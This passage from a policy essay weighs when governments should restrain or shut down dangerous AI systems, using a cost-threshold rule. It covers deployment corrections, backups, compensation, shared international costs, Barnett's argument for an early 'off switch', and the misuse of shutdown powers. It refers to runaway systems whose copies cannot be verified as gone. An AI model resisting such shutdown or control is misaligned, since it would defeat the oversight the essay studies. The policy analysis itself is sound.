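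Governments may not need to stop everything. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) suggest that developers prepare milder restrictions, such as blocking certain users, limiting how often people can use a model or preventing it from browsing the internet. In one of their scenarios, a company restricts its model for nearly everyone but exempts customers such as emergency services. These measures work only while the developer controls the model, so they suit a case like Fable 5 better than a runaway system.

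Backups also reduce C. Gruetzemacher argues that officials will authorize a shutdown more readily if they know the damage will be manageable, and he recommends protecting supplies of food, medicine and power. This seems likely, although he offers no experiment with real officials to support it. Backups would also help in a storm or an ordinary outage, so a government could justify much of the spending without settling any dispute about AI.

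Compensation moves the cost of a shutdown from the owner to taxpayers. It could still reduce the total cost if it discouraged lawsuits and reassured lenders, and it would give the owner less reason to fight the order. Generous payments might make operators careless, but a government could reduce that risk by paying in full only if the company had reported the problem promptly and given investigators access.

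Joint action by several hosts can lower the threshold the most when the harm is international. If other hosts agreed not to let the system restart, e would rise from 0.1 back to 0.5, and the threshold for a host that counted 5% of the harm would fall from 80% to 16%. If ten countries that each counted 5% of the harm also shared the $2 billion equally, each would pay $200 million and the threshold would fall to 1.6%.

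Sharing the cost would be unusual, because foreign taxpayers would help pay for a closure in Virginia or Abu Dhabi. But each contributing country would protect its own hospitals at a tenth of the price. Agreeing quickly on the evidence would be harder, particularly if some of it came from one country's intelligence agencies.

### Acting before it gets harder

Barnett argues that governments shouldn't wait for clear evidence before preparing to restrain AI. In terms of the rule, he expects C to rise as society comes to depend on AI and AI companies gain influence, perhaps by using their own models to persuade the public. He also expects e to fall as chips spread and models need less hardware. If C doubled and e halved, the threshold would quadruple, from 0.8% to 3.2% or from 16% to 64%.

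O'Brien and colleagues expected something similar in 2023. They noted that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its language model Galactica after three days, before many people depended on either. They feared that companies would be less willing to withdraw models once customers had built products on them.

Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse. One is the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. A few chips would be enough to run it, and nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy is gone. He also thinks governments may not recognize the point of no return until they have passed it, and concludes that they should act early.

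The objection is that governments would accept large costs on weak evidence. If the point of no return can't be identified, nobody can say how much a country loses by waiting another year. The same reasoning could justify stopping almost any new technology that somebody thinks might be catastrophic. Restraint could also delay medical treatments and other benefits, and the rule accounts for those delays only if officials include them in C.

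Barnett's case also depends on how L changes. More capable systems could do more harm, which would raise L and lower the threshold. If L doubled while C doubled and e halved, the threshold would rise from 0.8% to 1.6% instead of 3.2%. A government might even find it easier to justify acting later, if it were still able to act.

The objection is much stronger against a halt than against the preparations Barnett recommends for now. He wants governments to track AI chips, make companies report incidents and dangerous capabilities, protect whistleblowers and perhaps station inspectors at AI companies, as the United States does at nuclear plants. He says these steps would cost relatively little. His full plan for restraint also includes banning large training runs and restricting research, which would cost far more and need much better evidence.

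*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) similarly distinguishes an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work, from the decision to use it. The paper favors an eventual halt, but argues that people who disagree should still want the switch to exist.

Even a small risk could justify paying for a switch. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an incident that would do $500 billion of harm, and that a government could prevent 50% of the harm with a switch but only 10% without one. The switch would then be worth $2 billion a year to a host that counted all the harm, and $100 million a year to one that counted 5% of it. Those figures assume that officials would always use the switch in an incident, and they would halve if officials used it only half the time.

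A government with a standing power to shut down AI systems could also use it against a company it disliked, as Anthropic's defenders say the Pentagon did with its supply chain designation. The harm from such misuse is hard to put in dollars. Courts can limit the risk without delaying an emergency order if they review the order afterwards, as California has proposed.
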